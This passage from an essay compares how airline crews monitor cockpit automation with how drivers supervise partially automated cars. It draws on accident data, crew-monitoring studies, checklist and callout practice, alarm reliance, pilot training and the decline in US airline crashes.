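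The most often cited evidence comes from NTSB (1994), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. It identified 302 crew errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, add that 53 of the 70 failures involved an error that the board considered a cause of the accident.

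The 84% figure is weaker evidence about second pilots than it appears to be. The board selected accidents in which it had cited the crew, and when a crew's error leads to a crash, it is almost always because nobody corrected it in time. A high figure was therefore to be expected, however good second pilots generally are. Other samples give lower figures. The guide cites a study by Khatwa and Roelen that found monitoring or challenging problems in 31 of 108 crashes into terrain, or 29%. To judge how well second pilots catch errors, we would also need to know how many they catch on flights that land safely.

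First officers were the monitoring pilots on more than 80% of the accident flights, and they made 54 of the 70 monitoring and challenging errors. That is about what we would expect if they monitored as well as captains do, so the error count is not good evidence that junior pilots are too timid. The 80% figure is more suggestive, because if captains and first officers share the flying roughly equally, these accidents were much more common when the captain flew and the junior pilot had to do the challenging. However, captains may also keep the more difficult landings for themselves, which would have the same effect. In 16 cases, the captain's error was failing to abandon a landing approach, a decision that a first officer can prompt by speaking up.

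Observations of routine flights avoid looking only at accidents. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records how the crew handles errors. The guide draws on more than 15,000 such observations from 70 audits. Crews whose monitoring before takeoff was rated "poor" averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated "good" or "outstanding".

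This threefold difference is a correlation, and the guide acknowledges that fatigue or an overloaded schedule could cause both the poor monitoring and the errors. The same observer rated each crew's monitoring and recorded its errors, so a bad impression of the crew could have affected both. The guide's text sometimes applies the threefold figure to crews rated "marginal" too, but its table gives them 1.3 errors, less than double the figure for good crews. Only about 3% of crews were rated poor. Outstanding crews did no better than good ones, so there may be little to gain from pushing a competent crew to monitor harder.

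The group behind the guide also reviewed a smaller set of data, 188 reports that pilots at one US airline had filed about incidents involving poor monitoring. The pilot monitoring eventually caught the error that the crew should have noticed earlier in a third of the reports, and air traffic control caught it in another third. Controllers therefore sometimes act as a third crew member with separate information from radar, and drivers have no equivalent.

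### Do two people catch more automation errors than one?

Experiments can directly compare crews with individuals. In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The students performed a simplified flying task that included tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting their position. An automated aid told them when to respond, but it failed to mention an event six times and gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map another six times. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

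In the pairs, one student did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Adding "verify" to the aid's instructions did not help either. Warning participants about these specific kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

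If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, or 31%, two equally attentive people working independently would both miss an event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With this many participants, the experiment should have detected a benefit of that size, so the students in each pair evidently did not act as independent monitors.

The student pairs were also a poor imitation of an airline crew. They were new to the task, the second student was busy with arithmetic, and nobody had trained them to challenge each other. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published version, makes the same comparison between teams and individuals. A companion simulation at NASA used real pilots and also found automation bias in crews, but had no solo pilots for comparison. Cymek counts two aviation studies in which teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

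Research outside aviation gives some idea of why. In simulated chemical plants, people who shared the job of checking an automated system checked it less than people who worked alone. In one such study, two people together did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than one person did.

Cymek's own results are more encouraging. In two experiments, people searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. About 20 people in each experiment worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two, with one person inspecting the images after the other. Teams found more targets than individuals in both experiments. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but showed no sign of loafing when they were hidden.

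A second person can help, especially if they redo the work without seeing the first answer. Many cockpit checks don't work this way because the pilot monitoring has usually just watched the other pilot make the selection. I expect real crews to do better than Skitka's students but much worse than two people working independently. I also expect them to be better at catching each other's slips than the automation's.

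### Asiana Flight 214

On a clear morning in July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The captain flying was new to the 777, an instructor was monitoring him, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The aircraft had slowed from its target of 137 knots to a little over 100, and none of the three pilots acted on the falling speed until it was too late to climb away.

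The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was holding the speed, but an earlier selection had left it in a mode that would not add thrust. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, federal investigators attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. All four can affect several people at once, so a third pilot added much less protection than an independent check would have.

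### Flying with one pilot

If second pilots are imperfect monitors, an airline might ask whether it needs them. There are two main proposals for using fewer pilots. Dubois explains in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that under extended minimum crew operations, a pilot could be alone at the controls during cruise. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

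The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether either would be feasible. The resulting *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers both. *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend a change. Large airliners still fly with two pilots in 2026.

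This conclusion means that supporters of a smaller crew have not met their burden of proof. It is not a measurement of how much safety a second pilot adds, and it leaves open what a redesigned cockpit might allow. It also concerns more than monitoring. IFALPA, which opposes smaller crews and whose members' jobs depend on the outcome, lists the main risks as workload, threats that a lone pilot fails to manage, incapacitation, fatigue and security. Even a second pilot who monitored badly would be valuable if the first had a heart attack.

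Regulators have not accepted one pilot alone at the controls even in cruise, when the second pilot would still be on board and the Flight Safety Foundation's guide considers path errors least likely and easiest to correct. Yet a lone driver may supervise partial automation in heavy traffic. One reason for the difference is that an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. Another is that cars already had only one driver before automation, so nobody had to justify removing a second.

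### Passengers and test operators on the road

The nearest thing to a second pilot in an ordinary car is a front-seat passenger. Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer (2008) had people drive a simulator while talking either to a passenger or to someone on a mobile phone. Drivers made more errors on the phone. Passengers talked about the traffic, and both driver and passenger simplified their speech when driving became more demanding. But the drivers were steering by hand, so the experiment does not show that a passenger would notice an automation failure.

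Passengers can also make driving more dangerous. In US crash data, the risk of death for 16- and 17-year-old drivers rises with the number of passengers they carry. A passenger has no assigned task, may be asleep or reading, and cannot easily take over the driving. Many trips have no passenger. A driver could still ask a willing passenger to speak up about anything that looks wrong, as a second pilot would, but a carmaker could not count on this as a safeguard.

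Uber originally put two people in each of its self-driving test cars, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat, but switched to one in late 2017. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The lone operator had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, and also faulted Uber for poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency.

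A second operator would very probably have noticed the first one's phone. It is much easier to see that the person beside you has stopped watching the road than to detect a rare software failure, and most people would behave differently with a colleague next to them. The Northwest crew with their laptops show that this is not guaranteed. There is less reason to think that a second operator would have spotted Herzberg in time. Uber had said that the second person's job was mainly to record data, and the experiments with pairs give little reason to expect someone busy with a laptop to catch such a failure. Uber put two people in its cars when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. A driver-facing camera can also detect that someone is looking at a phone, but it can't check the road as a second operator can.

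Robotaxi companies have generally not copied the airlines' two-pilot crew. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, one employee supervised from the front passenger seat. In its San Francisco Bay Area service, one employee sat behind the wheel. Waymo carries passengers with no employee on board, and its remote staff provide guidance when a car's software requests help. They do not watch each car continuously, so they can help with problems the software recognises but not with failures it does not detect.

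## Checklists, callouts and the timing of tasks

Nobody can see whether a pilot facing the instruments is taking them in, so airlines tie monitoring to acts that the other pilot can see or hear, such as pointing at a number or saying it aloud. *Flight Path Monitoring*, a set of NASA workshop slides (Burian, 2016), lists missed or late callouts among the signs that a pilot's monitoring has lapsed. Pilots need such signs because the aircraft nearly always does what they set it to do, so most lapses would otherwise go unnoticed.

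### How a checklist works

Before most checklists, a pilot sets the controls from memory in a fixed sequence called a flow. The pilots then use the checklist to go over the most critical items again. In the usual method, called challenge and response, one pilot reads out an item and the other checks it and answers with its state. For example, the response to "landing gear" is "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked down. After the last item, the reader announces that the checklist is complete.

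The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines against generic checklist responses such as "set", because pilots are more likely to catch a mistake if they name the actual position. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances at a panel, sees nothing odd and answers "Set" to the pressurisation item. In August 2005, a Helios Airways crew missed a wrong pressurisation setting during their preparations and again in two checklists. They apparently mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different one, kept climbing and passed out from lack of oxygen. The Boeing 737 flew on autopilot until its engines stopped, and all 121 people aboard died.

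Crews can also forget to start a checklist. The FAA recommends tying the start to an event that is hard to miss, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet before the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway. A checklist that a crew may do at any time while taxiing depends on somebody remembering it, and it takes a pilot's eyes off the taxiway. If a crew loses its place after an interruption, it should restart that part of the checklist.

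For aircraft with one pilot, the FAA recommends mounting the checklists for take-off and landing on the instrument panel and, where possible, having the pilot touch each control. This is the cockpit procedure closest to one a lone driver could use. Touching a control makes it harder to answer a checklist item without looking, but nobody else is there to notice if the pilot skips it.

### Saying what the autopilot will do

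Some airlines teach a sequence called "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene" for changes to the autopilot or flight computer. As in the heading change described earlier, one pilot checks the other's entry before it takes effect, and both then watch the result.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports good and bad examples of the first step from ordinary flights. One first officer set up a change to the climb and paused until the captain had looked at it. On another flight, a controller asked for 270 knots once the aircraft was above 10,000 feet, but the captain entered and activated that speed at 9,000 feet. The aircraft immediately accelerated past the 250-knot limit that applies below 10,000 feet. The number was correct, so a colleague could catch the error only by working out what the aircraft would do next.

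The Flight Safety Foundation's guide builds such a prediction into its callouts for altitude changes. In a climb to 13,000 feet, for example, both pilots point to the selected altitude and confirm it. With 1,000 feet left, the pilot flying says "1,000 to go, expect ALT HOLD", which is the mode label that should appear when the aircraft levels off. The pilot monitoring says "Out of 12 for 13,000". When the label appears, the pilot flying reads it aloud. Predicting the label gives the pilot flying a reason to look for it, and saying the prediction aloud lets the other pilot catch a mistake before the aircraft is due to level off.

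Other talk can interfere with callouts. Since 1981, the US "sterile cockpit" rule has banned non-essential conversation and activity during taxi, take-off and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The guide suggests extending the ban to the last 1,000 feet before any level-off. Required talk can also interfere. According to the FAA, one airline had its pilots make a passenger announcement as they passed 10,000 feet, just when controllers were likely to give them a new altitude or radio frequency. The airline dropped the requirement after a review.

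### Areas of vulnerability

Pilots cannot watch everything closely for a whole flight, so the Flight Safety Foundation's guide recommends varying how closely they watch. It defines an area of vulnerability as a stretch where a path error is more likely or would have worse consequences, and grades these areas by how much time is left to correct an error:

| Vulnerability | In the air | On the ground | Other tasks |
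|---|---|---|---|
| High | Turns, speed changes, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, flight close to the ground | Approaching or crossing a runway | Avoid them if possible |
| Medium | Other climbs and descents, other flight below 10,000 feet | All other movement | The pilot monitoring may do short, essential ones |
| Low | Straight and level cruise above 10,000 feet | Stopped with the parking brake set | Either pilot may eat or do paperwork while the other watches |

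The guide describes three rates of looking, based on how often a pilot flying by hand would need to look in level flight, when approaching a change, and during the change. It doesn't specify looks per minute. Crews use quiet periods to prepare for busy ones, for instance by discussing the approach before the descent begins. If the workload becomes too high, they can often reduce it by stopping and setting the brake while taxiing, or by refusing a late runway change or abandoning the approach while in the air.

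The guide bases this scheme on incident reports and professional experience, not a trial. It cites a NASA review of 107 reports about interruptions and distractions, in which monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot made up 69% of the neglected tasks. In the guide's 188 airline reports on poor monitoring, 66% of the monitoring errors happened during climb, descent, approach or landing. Short flights spend much of their time in those phases, so that share alone does not show a higher risk per minute. Dismukes and Berman provide better support, since they saw more errors in some short phases than in cruise, which usually lasts longer. But pilots also have more to do in those phases, which gives them more chances to make errors.

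One report in the guide shows how the scheme can fail. A crew was cruising at 33,000 feet when a flight attendant called about a water leak in a lavatory. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, to look up how to shut the water off. While they discussed it, they missed a 60-degree left turn and went 15 to 20 nautical miles off course. Cruise was a good time to deal with the leak, but only until the next turn, and neither pilot was tracking when that would come.

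### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 scheduled flights at three airlines to find out how well crews follow these procedures. He recorded every difference he saw between what crews did and the written procedures, however minor. Dismukes and Berman call these differences "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible, such as delaying a callout to listen to a controller.

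| Type of deviation | Number | Share corrected | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 14% | Skipping the flow and going straight to the checklist (48) |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% | Late or missing callouts (211) |
| Flying, planning and operating systems | 314 | 35% | Setting up systems wrongly (62) |
| All | 899 | 18% | |

The flights averaged 15 deviations each, with a range from 1 to 38. The other pilot caught 63% of the deviations that anyone corrected. When monitoring, captains pointed out 28% of the first officers' deviations, while first officers pointed out 12% of the captains'. The study does not show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often.

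Pilots may have noticed more than 18% of the deviations and let some pass. An earlier study of airline flights found that crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study found 63%. Dismukes and Berman think their figure is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations. They also estimate that crews went wrong in well under 1% of the opportunities to do so, but this depends on how one counts opportunities. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and the average across all flights was 3.2 checklist deviations, or about 1.6 per 100 items. The rate falls below 1% only if each item counts as several opportunities.

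On the 31 flights whose outcomes the researchers examined in detail, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, and about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed. Some of these states were serious. Eleven approaches did not meet the airline's limits for speed, path or engine power at some stage. In eight of them, the crew continued to land from below the height at which the airline required them to abandon the approach. All eight aircraft stabilized before landing, one only 200 feet above the ground.

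Dismukes and Berman offer several somewhat speculative explanations for pilots' errors in checklists and monitoring. Practised actions become so automatic that a pilot may answer before looking, or may look at a switch and see it in its usual position even when it isn't. Pilots may also confuse a memory of setting the switch today with one from an earlier flight. Interruptions make them forget to start a checklist. One checklist repeated almost the whole flow (the sequence of actions pilots perform from memory), so doing both may have seemed pointless. Pilots may leave small deviations alone because constant correction makes the cockpit tense.

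They also blame hurry, but their own data give little support for this. The 15 late flights did not have significantly more deviations than the others. Crews on their first day together had more deviations than other crews, at 18.6 per flight compared with 13.9. However, a crew can feel rushed on a punctual flight, and a single observer could not have seen everything, particularly while taking notes.

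### When the alarm becomes the main check

About 140 of the 211 late or missing callouts were "1,000 feet to go", which pilots either omitted or said only after an automatic chime had sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this callout about a third of the time. Its purpose is to have a person check the altitude independently of the equipment. A pilot who waits for the chime is not making an independent check, and if the crew has selected the wrong altitude, the chime will not sound at the right one.

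Earl Wiener warned that a device installed as a backup can become the main check. The 1988 crash of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 at Dallas shows what can happen when the backup fails. Before take-off, the crew chatted about matters unrelated to the flight, seven years after the ban on such talk. They had not set the wing flaps, which the aircraft needed to climb safely. The aircraft had an alarm for this mistake, but it was not working. The aircraft crashed moments after leaving the ground, and 14 people died.

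*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists two accidents, in the United States in August 1987 and at Madrid in August 2008, in which the crew had not set the flaps and no warning sounded. Dismukes and Berman also counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

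When the alarm is silent, the flaps are normally set, but the alarm may also be broken. The crashes don't show that pilots would be safer without the alarm, because they don't include the take-offs where it prevented an accident. Pilots have filed many reports of abandoning a take-off because the alarm sounded.

Suppose that crews forget the flaps on one take-off in 10,000, and that the alarm fails to sound on one in 1,000 of those occasions. A crew will then take off without flaps once in 10 million flights. If trust in the alarm makes crews forget ten times as often, the figure rises to once in a million, which is still 100 times better than having no alarm. In general, an alarm stops being useful when reliance on it multiplies the human's misses by

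1 ÷ (share of problems that the alarm misses)

If a flap alarm failed once in a thousand times, pilots would have to forget the flaps a thousand times as often to cancel out its benefit. A car's warning system has to recognise hazards in traffic, which is much harder than sensing the position of a flap. If it missed one hazard in five, a driver who relied on it and overlooked five times as many hazards would be no safer than before. It is therefore much less safe for drivers to rely on their alarms than it is for pilots.

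### A descent and a motorway trip

The two trips below each take 40 minutes. The airliner starts in cruise and ends on the runway. The car joins a motorway, passes an interchange and some roadworks, meets a stopped vehicle and leaves at its exit. The durations are my own assumptions.

| Busy period | Length | Does the supervisor know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Airliner** | | |
| Starting the descent | 1 minute | Yes |
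| Levelling off on the way down | 1 minute | Usually |
| Turning and slowing for the approach | 4 minutes | Mostly |
| Final approach and landing | 5 minutes | Yes |
| **Car** | | |
| Joining and leaving the motorway | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Traffic merging at the interchange | 2 minutes | The place, but not the traffic |
| Roadworks | 5 minutes | If the map is up to date |
| Stopped vehicle | 8 seconds | No |

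During cruise, the crew can prepare for nearly all of its 11 busy minutes. Surprises such as a late change of runway do happen, but the crew can often refuse them or ask for more time.

With a current map, the driver can anticipate nine busy minutes, but the stopped vehicle appears in one of the other 31. At 70 miles per hour, a vehicle that comes into view 250 metres ahead is eight seconds away, and the driver has to start braking well before that. If a lorry in front hides the vehicle and then swerves, the driver has even less time. A driver who watched carefully only during the nine scheduled minutes would be relaxing when the most urgent hazard appeared.

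The Flight Safety Foundation's guide rates cruise as an area of low vulnerability because the path is stable and there is ample time to correct an error. It never gives that rating to an aircraft moving on the ground, even one taxiing slowly far from a runway. By the same standard, a car reaches low vulnerability only when parked, so even an empty stretch of motorway is not equivalent to cruise. In areas of medium vulnerability, the guide allows the pilot monitoring to do short tasks while the pilot flying keeps watching, but a lone driver has nobody to share these roles with.

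Drivers can still use the map to decide when to watch more closely, but not to decide when it is safe to look away. Like flight crews, they can also move tasks to a better time, by setting the navigation before departure and answering messages at a service area.

### What a car could build in

Four cockpit procedures could work in a car without a second person:

| Cockpit procedure | Possible version in a car |
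|---|---|
| Checks before departure | The car tests its cameras and radar, and will not start the automation if one is blocked |
| Spoken mode changes | The car announces "steering off, speed control on" |
| Confirmation before activation | The car displays a proposed lane change and waits for the driver to approve it |
| Areas of vulnerability | The car hands back control well before a mapped hazard |

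The sensor check is the simplest. Mud can block a radar behind the grille, and a mattress on the roof can block a camera. The driver can clear either one but must first know about it. A check at the start of the trip would not be enough, because a puddle can disable the radar during the drive. The Dallas crash is a good argument for continuous self-tests that warn the driver when a warning system is not working.

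Clear announcements matter most when only part of the automation switches off. If steering assistance stops while the car keeps holding its speed, the driver may feel no change until the next bend. Cars often mark such changes with a subtle signal, which drivers may miss as easily as pilots miss mode labels. A spoken message stating what has stopped and what is still on would leave the driver less to interpret. Designers should reserve spoken messages for changes that matter, or drivers will learn to ignore them.

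A lane change that needs the driver's approval follows the airlines' sequence closely. The driver checks the mirrors and blind spot, approves the move, watches it, and steers back if something is wrong. But approval could become as automatic as answering "Set". After a hundred safe proposals, a driver may press the button first and look afterwards, if at all. A car with a driver-facing camera could delay the lane change until the driver had looked towards the new lane, though the camera could not detect whether the driver had seen anything there.

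Early handback would put the driver in control before the road became difficult. A handback one mile ahead of roadworks gives about 51 seconds at 70 miles per hour. The danger is that drivers come to expect it. If the car has handed back control before every set of roadworks for a year, the driver will take the absence of a handback as a sign that the road ahead is clear, even when a crew has closed a lane and the closure is not yet on the map. The handback would then have become the main check, like the altitude chime.

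Other procedures depend on a second person. Challenge and response, for example, requires someone other than the person who set the control. The car could take over a small part of the sterile cockpit rule by holding back calls and messages near junctions. Passengers could also keep quiet there, but the driver would have to ask them.

### Fixed rules for using automation

Casner and Hutchins propose that drivers also adopt their own procedures. They borrow a scheme that Asaf Degani and Wiener devised for pilots, in which a general philosophy leads to policies for particular situations, and those lead to procedures. A driver's philosophy might be to use highway automation because it discourages pointless overtaking. One policy would be never to turn it on when drowsy, since a drowsy driver needs more to do. A procedure might set a fixed place to rest the hands and feet, because drivers tend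 to move their feet away from the brake when the automation is on. Casner and Hutchins want drivers to make these decisions before they get into the car.

Deciding beforehand is sensible, but the rule about drowsiness depends on tired people judging how tired they are. The FAA's advice on starting checklists suggests tying the rule to an event instead. "Off at the first roadworks sign" and "off after two hours at the wheel" are easier to follow than "off when I feel tired". Still, a driver who breaks a private rule usually has nobody to point it out, whereas an airline pilot who ignores a procedure may hear about it from a colleague or an examiner.

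No published study appears to have tested whether drivers who adopt such rules supervise better or crash less. Casner and Hutchins cite experiments in which even simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how people perceived and used automation. That is encouraging, but those experiments tested the effects of giving people information about a system, not whether drivers would keep following a rule after months of trouble-free trips.

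## How pilots and drivers are trained to supervise automation

A driver can buy a car with partial automation and switch the system on during the drive home. An airline pilot needs a licence, a qualification for the particular aircraft and supervised experience before starting normal flying duties, and must keep passing checks afterwards.

### From first licence to recurrent training

US airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree programs with 1,000 or 1,250. European airlines can hire first officers with about 200 hours, so regulators disagree about how much general experience a pilot needs.

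The pilot then trains for a type rating, which covers one model of airliner. To earn it, the pilot learns the aircraft's systems, including the autopilot's modes, practises in a simulator and passes a check. The pilot's first scheduled flights are with a training captain.

After that, pilots return to the simulator every six to twelve months, depending on their rank and the airline's programme. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the traditional drills include an engine failure at the speed beyond which it is too late to stop the take-off, approaches on one engine, and recovery from a sudden change in the wind. US rules also require hand-flown exercises in slow flight, stall recovery, bounced landings and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

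### Colgan Air Flight 3407

Training in how to monitor and several of the hand-flown exercises became compulsory only after a crash. On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The captain reduced power, the crew lowered the landing gear, and the aircraft lost 50 knots in 22 seconds. Neither pilot acted on the falling speed before the control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain then pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

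Congress responded in 2010 with a law that led the FAA to raise the minimum experience for first officers from about 250 hours to 1,500. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 2,000 hours, so this change would not have disqualified either of them. An FAA rule of November 2013 addressed what had gone wrong more directly by requiring airlines to train pilots in monitoring and in recovering from full stalls, but it gave airlines until March 2019 to comply.

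The long delay makes it hard to judge what the rule achieved. US passenger airlines had no crash on the scale of the Colgan crash until January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington. Unless airlines introduced the monitoring training early, it can't be the reason for the first ten years without such a crash.

### What the FAA wants airlines to teach

The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path recommends that monitoring training teach pilots to switch between tasks without neglecting the aircraft's path, recognise when a colleague has stopped monitoring, and intervene in stages. For example, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high" when an instrument shows the aircraft slightly above its descent path. If the pilot flying ignores two such calls, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the approach. Airlines may meet the rules underlying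 the guidance in other ways.

Pilots should also learn rough values for the numbers they enter into the flight computer or receive from it, so that they can recognize gross errors. The guidance cites an industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of such errors. It also advises pilots to mentally fly the aircraft while the autopilot is on. This is good advice, but Casner and Schooler's simulator study showed that mind wandering makes it hard to follow.

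The FAA's guidance encourages hand flying because airline pilots usually do it only during take-off and landing. It recommends that airlines let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights, with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when this is sensible, given the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is. The FAA discourages quotas for hand flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, which suggests it knew of no well-supported figure.

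The guidance recommends that simulator training include surprises and complete scenarios. An exercise on a runaway trim system, for instance, should continue until the pilot has landed the damaged aircraft, because stopping once the aircraft is stable would leave out much of the difficulty.

### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. All had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers. Only two still practised, at least sometimes, without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

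The pilots' physical skills held up fairly well. When they flew an arrival by hand on basic instruments, they missed 15% of speed targets and 10% of altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had much more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight or work out what was wrong:

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who went wrong, out of 16 |
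|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. When an instrument failed, nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but many did not compare the failed instrument with the others. During the airspeed failure, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times.

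Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills when they daydream instead of following what the automation does. Correlations from only 16 pilots can't establish this, and pilots who understood the flight less well may have found it harder to stay interested.

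The experiment also did not test the same 747 pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it could not directly measure how much skill they had lost. Their copilot had been told not to point out mistakes, and a normal crew would probably have caught some of them. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure skill loss directly, by training pilots to a set standard and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

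If driving skills fade in the same way, an experienced driver who relies on automation will probably still be able to steer. The greater worry is losing the habit of predicting what other road users will do. A driver who looks at the road only when the car prompts them misses the constant practice that an attentive supervisor gets.

### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

The 747 pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others. An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Kent Williams, published in 2013, may explain why. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 active 747 pilots in the experiment responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar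 ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

The drills had taught pilots how to respond once they knew what was happening, but had given them little practice in identifying the problem. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from surprise. Still, perfect performance in a rehearsed drill is poor evidence that a pilot is ready for the same event in flight.

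Varied practice appears to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and five colleagues (2018) had 20 airline pilots practise handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated the same few failures in blocks. The first time the other ten met each problem, they knew only that something would fail. The timing of the failure, the side affected and the wind also kept changing for them.

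The group given varied practice took longer to identify failures during practice. But when both groups faced an unexpected combination of engine and rudder trouble, the varied-practice group understood it better and flew better. The groups did not differ significantly when the surprise was a false airspeed reading. Varied practice therefore helped pilots deal with new forms of the problems they had practised, but did not make them noticeably better at dealing with surprises in general. The groups were small, and the tests came soon after the practice, so the benefit might not last until the next simulator session.

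This suggests that practising with faded lane markings in several settings would help drivers handle faded markings elsewhere, but it might do little to prepare them for a car that fails to detect a stopped lorry.

### Did training make airlines safer?

Casner and Hutchins credit training with much of the fall in US airline crashes in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were teaching pilots about automation, the limits of human attention and how the two work together. In their account, radar and jet engines brought the crash rate down steeply in the 1960s, and then progress levelled off. The rate did not drop immediately after the FAA mandated ground proximity warnings in 1974 or collision warnings in 1993, and it stayed level between 1983 and 1996 while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. Casner and Hutchins argue that little besides training changed in the late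 1990s and early 2000s, with few further changes to cockpit automation, none to regulation and no abrupt changes in the pool of pilots.

This leaves out at least one important change. In the late 1990s, airlines began to fit enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Older systems measured only the height above the ground directly below, so their warning of a steep mountain ahead could come very late. The FAA made the enhanced systems compulsory and set a 2005 deadline for existing airliners. Cockpit equipment and regulation thus changed while the crash rate was falling.

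The crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer, and the Boeing 757 turned towards mountains. The ground proximity warning sounded only about 12 seconds before impact, and 159 people died. Better training in checking the computer's route might have prevented the crash, but so might an earlier warning. Airlines later adopted both, so a later fall in such crashes is not enough to tell which one was responsible.

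The level crash rate after 1974 is also weak evidence that the first warnings achieved little. Suppose airlines have 25 crashes a year, five of them into terrain, and a new warning prevents half of those five. The average falls to 22.5. But a count that averages 25 typically varies by about five from year to year by chance, so the improvement would be hard to see on a graph of all crashes. Wiener and Curry looked at terrain crashes separately and reported that they fell dramatically.

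Better engines are a less convincing rival explanation for this period because their reliability improved gradually as airlines replaced older aircraft, which would explain a long, slow decline better than a fairly sudden one. The timing of training does not fit very closely either. Crew resource management training began to spread around 1980, well before the crash rate started to fall again, although training about automation came later.

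Pilots may also have received too little training in automation. The NASA slides *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, from about 2014, criticize airlines for shortening ground school and not teaching pilots a conceptual model of how the automation works. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, similarly argues that training had not kept up with the technology. Petitt adds that an airline that measures safety by the absence of accidents has no numbers to justify more training.

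Training very probably contributed to the decline in crashes, but the graph can't show that it was the main cause. If terrain warnings caused much of the decline, carmakers may save more lives by improving automatic emergency braking than by teaching drivers about the limits of attention.

### What car buyers learn

Airlines also tried longer manuals. Casner and Hutchins report that the operations manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, while the one for an Airbus A320 now has about 2,700. No pilot could memorise all that, so the industry also began teaching general principles.

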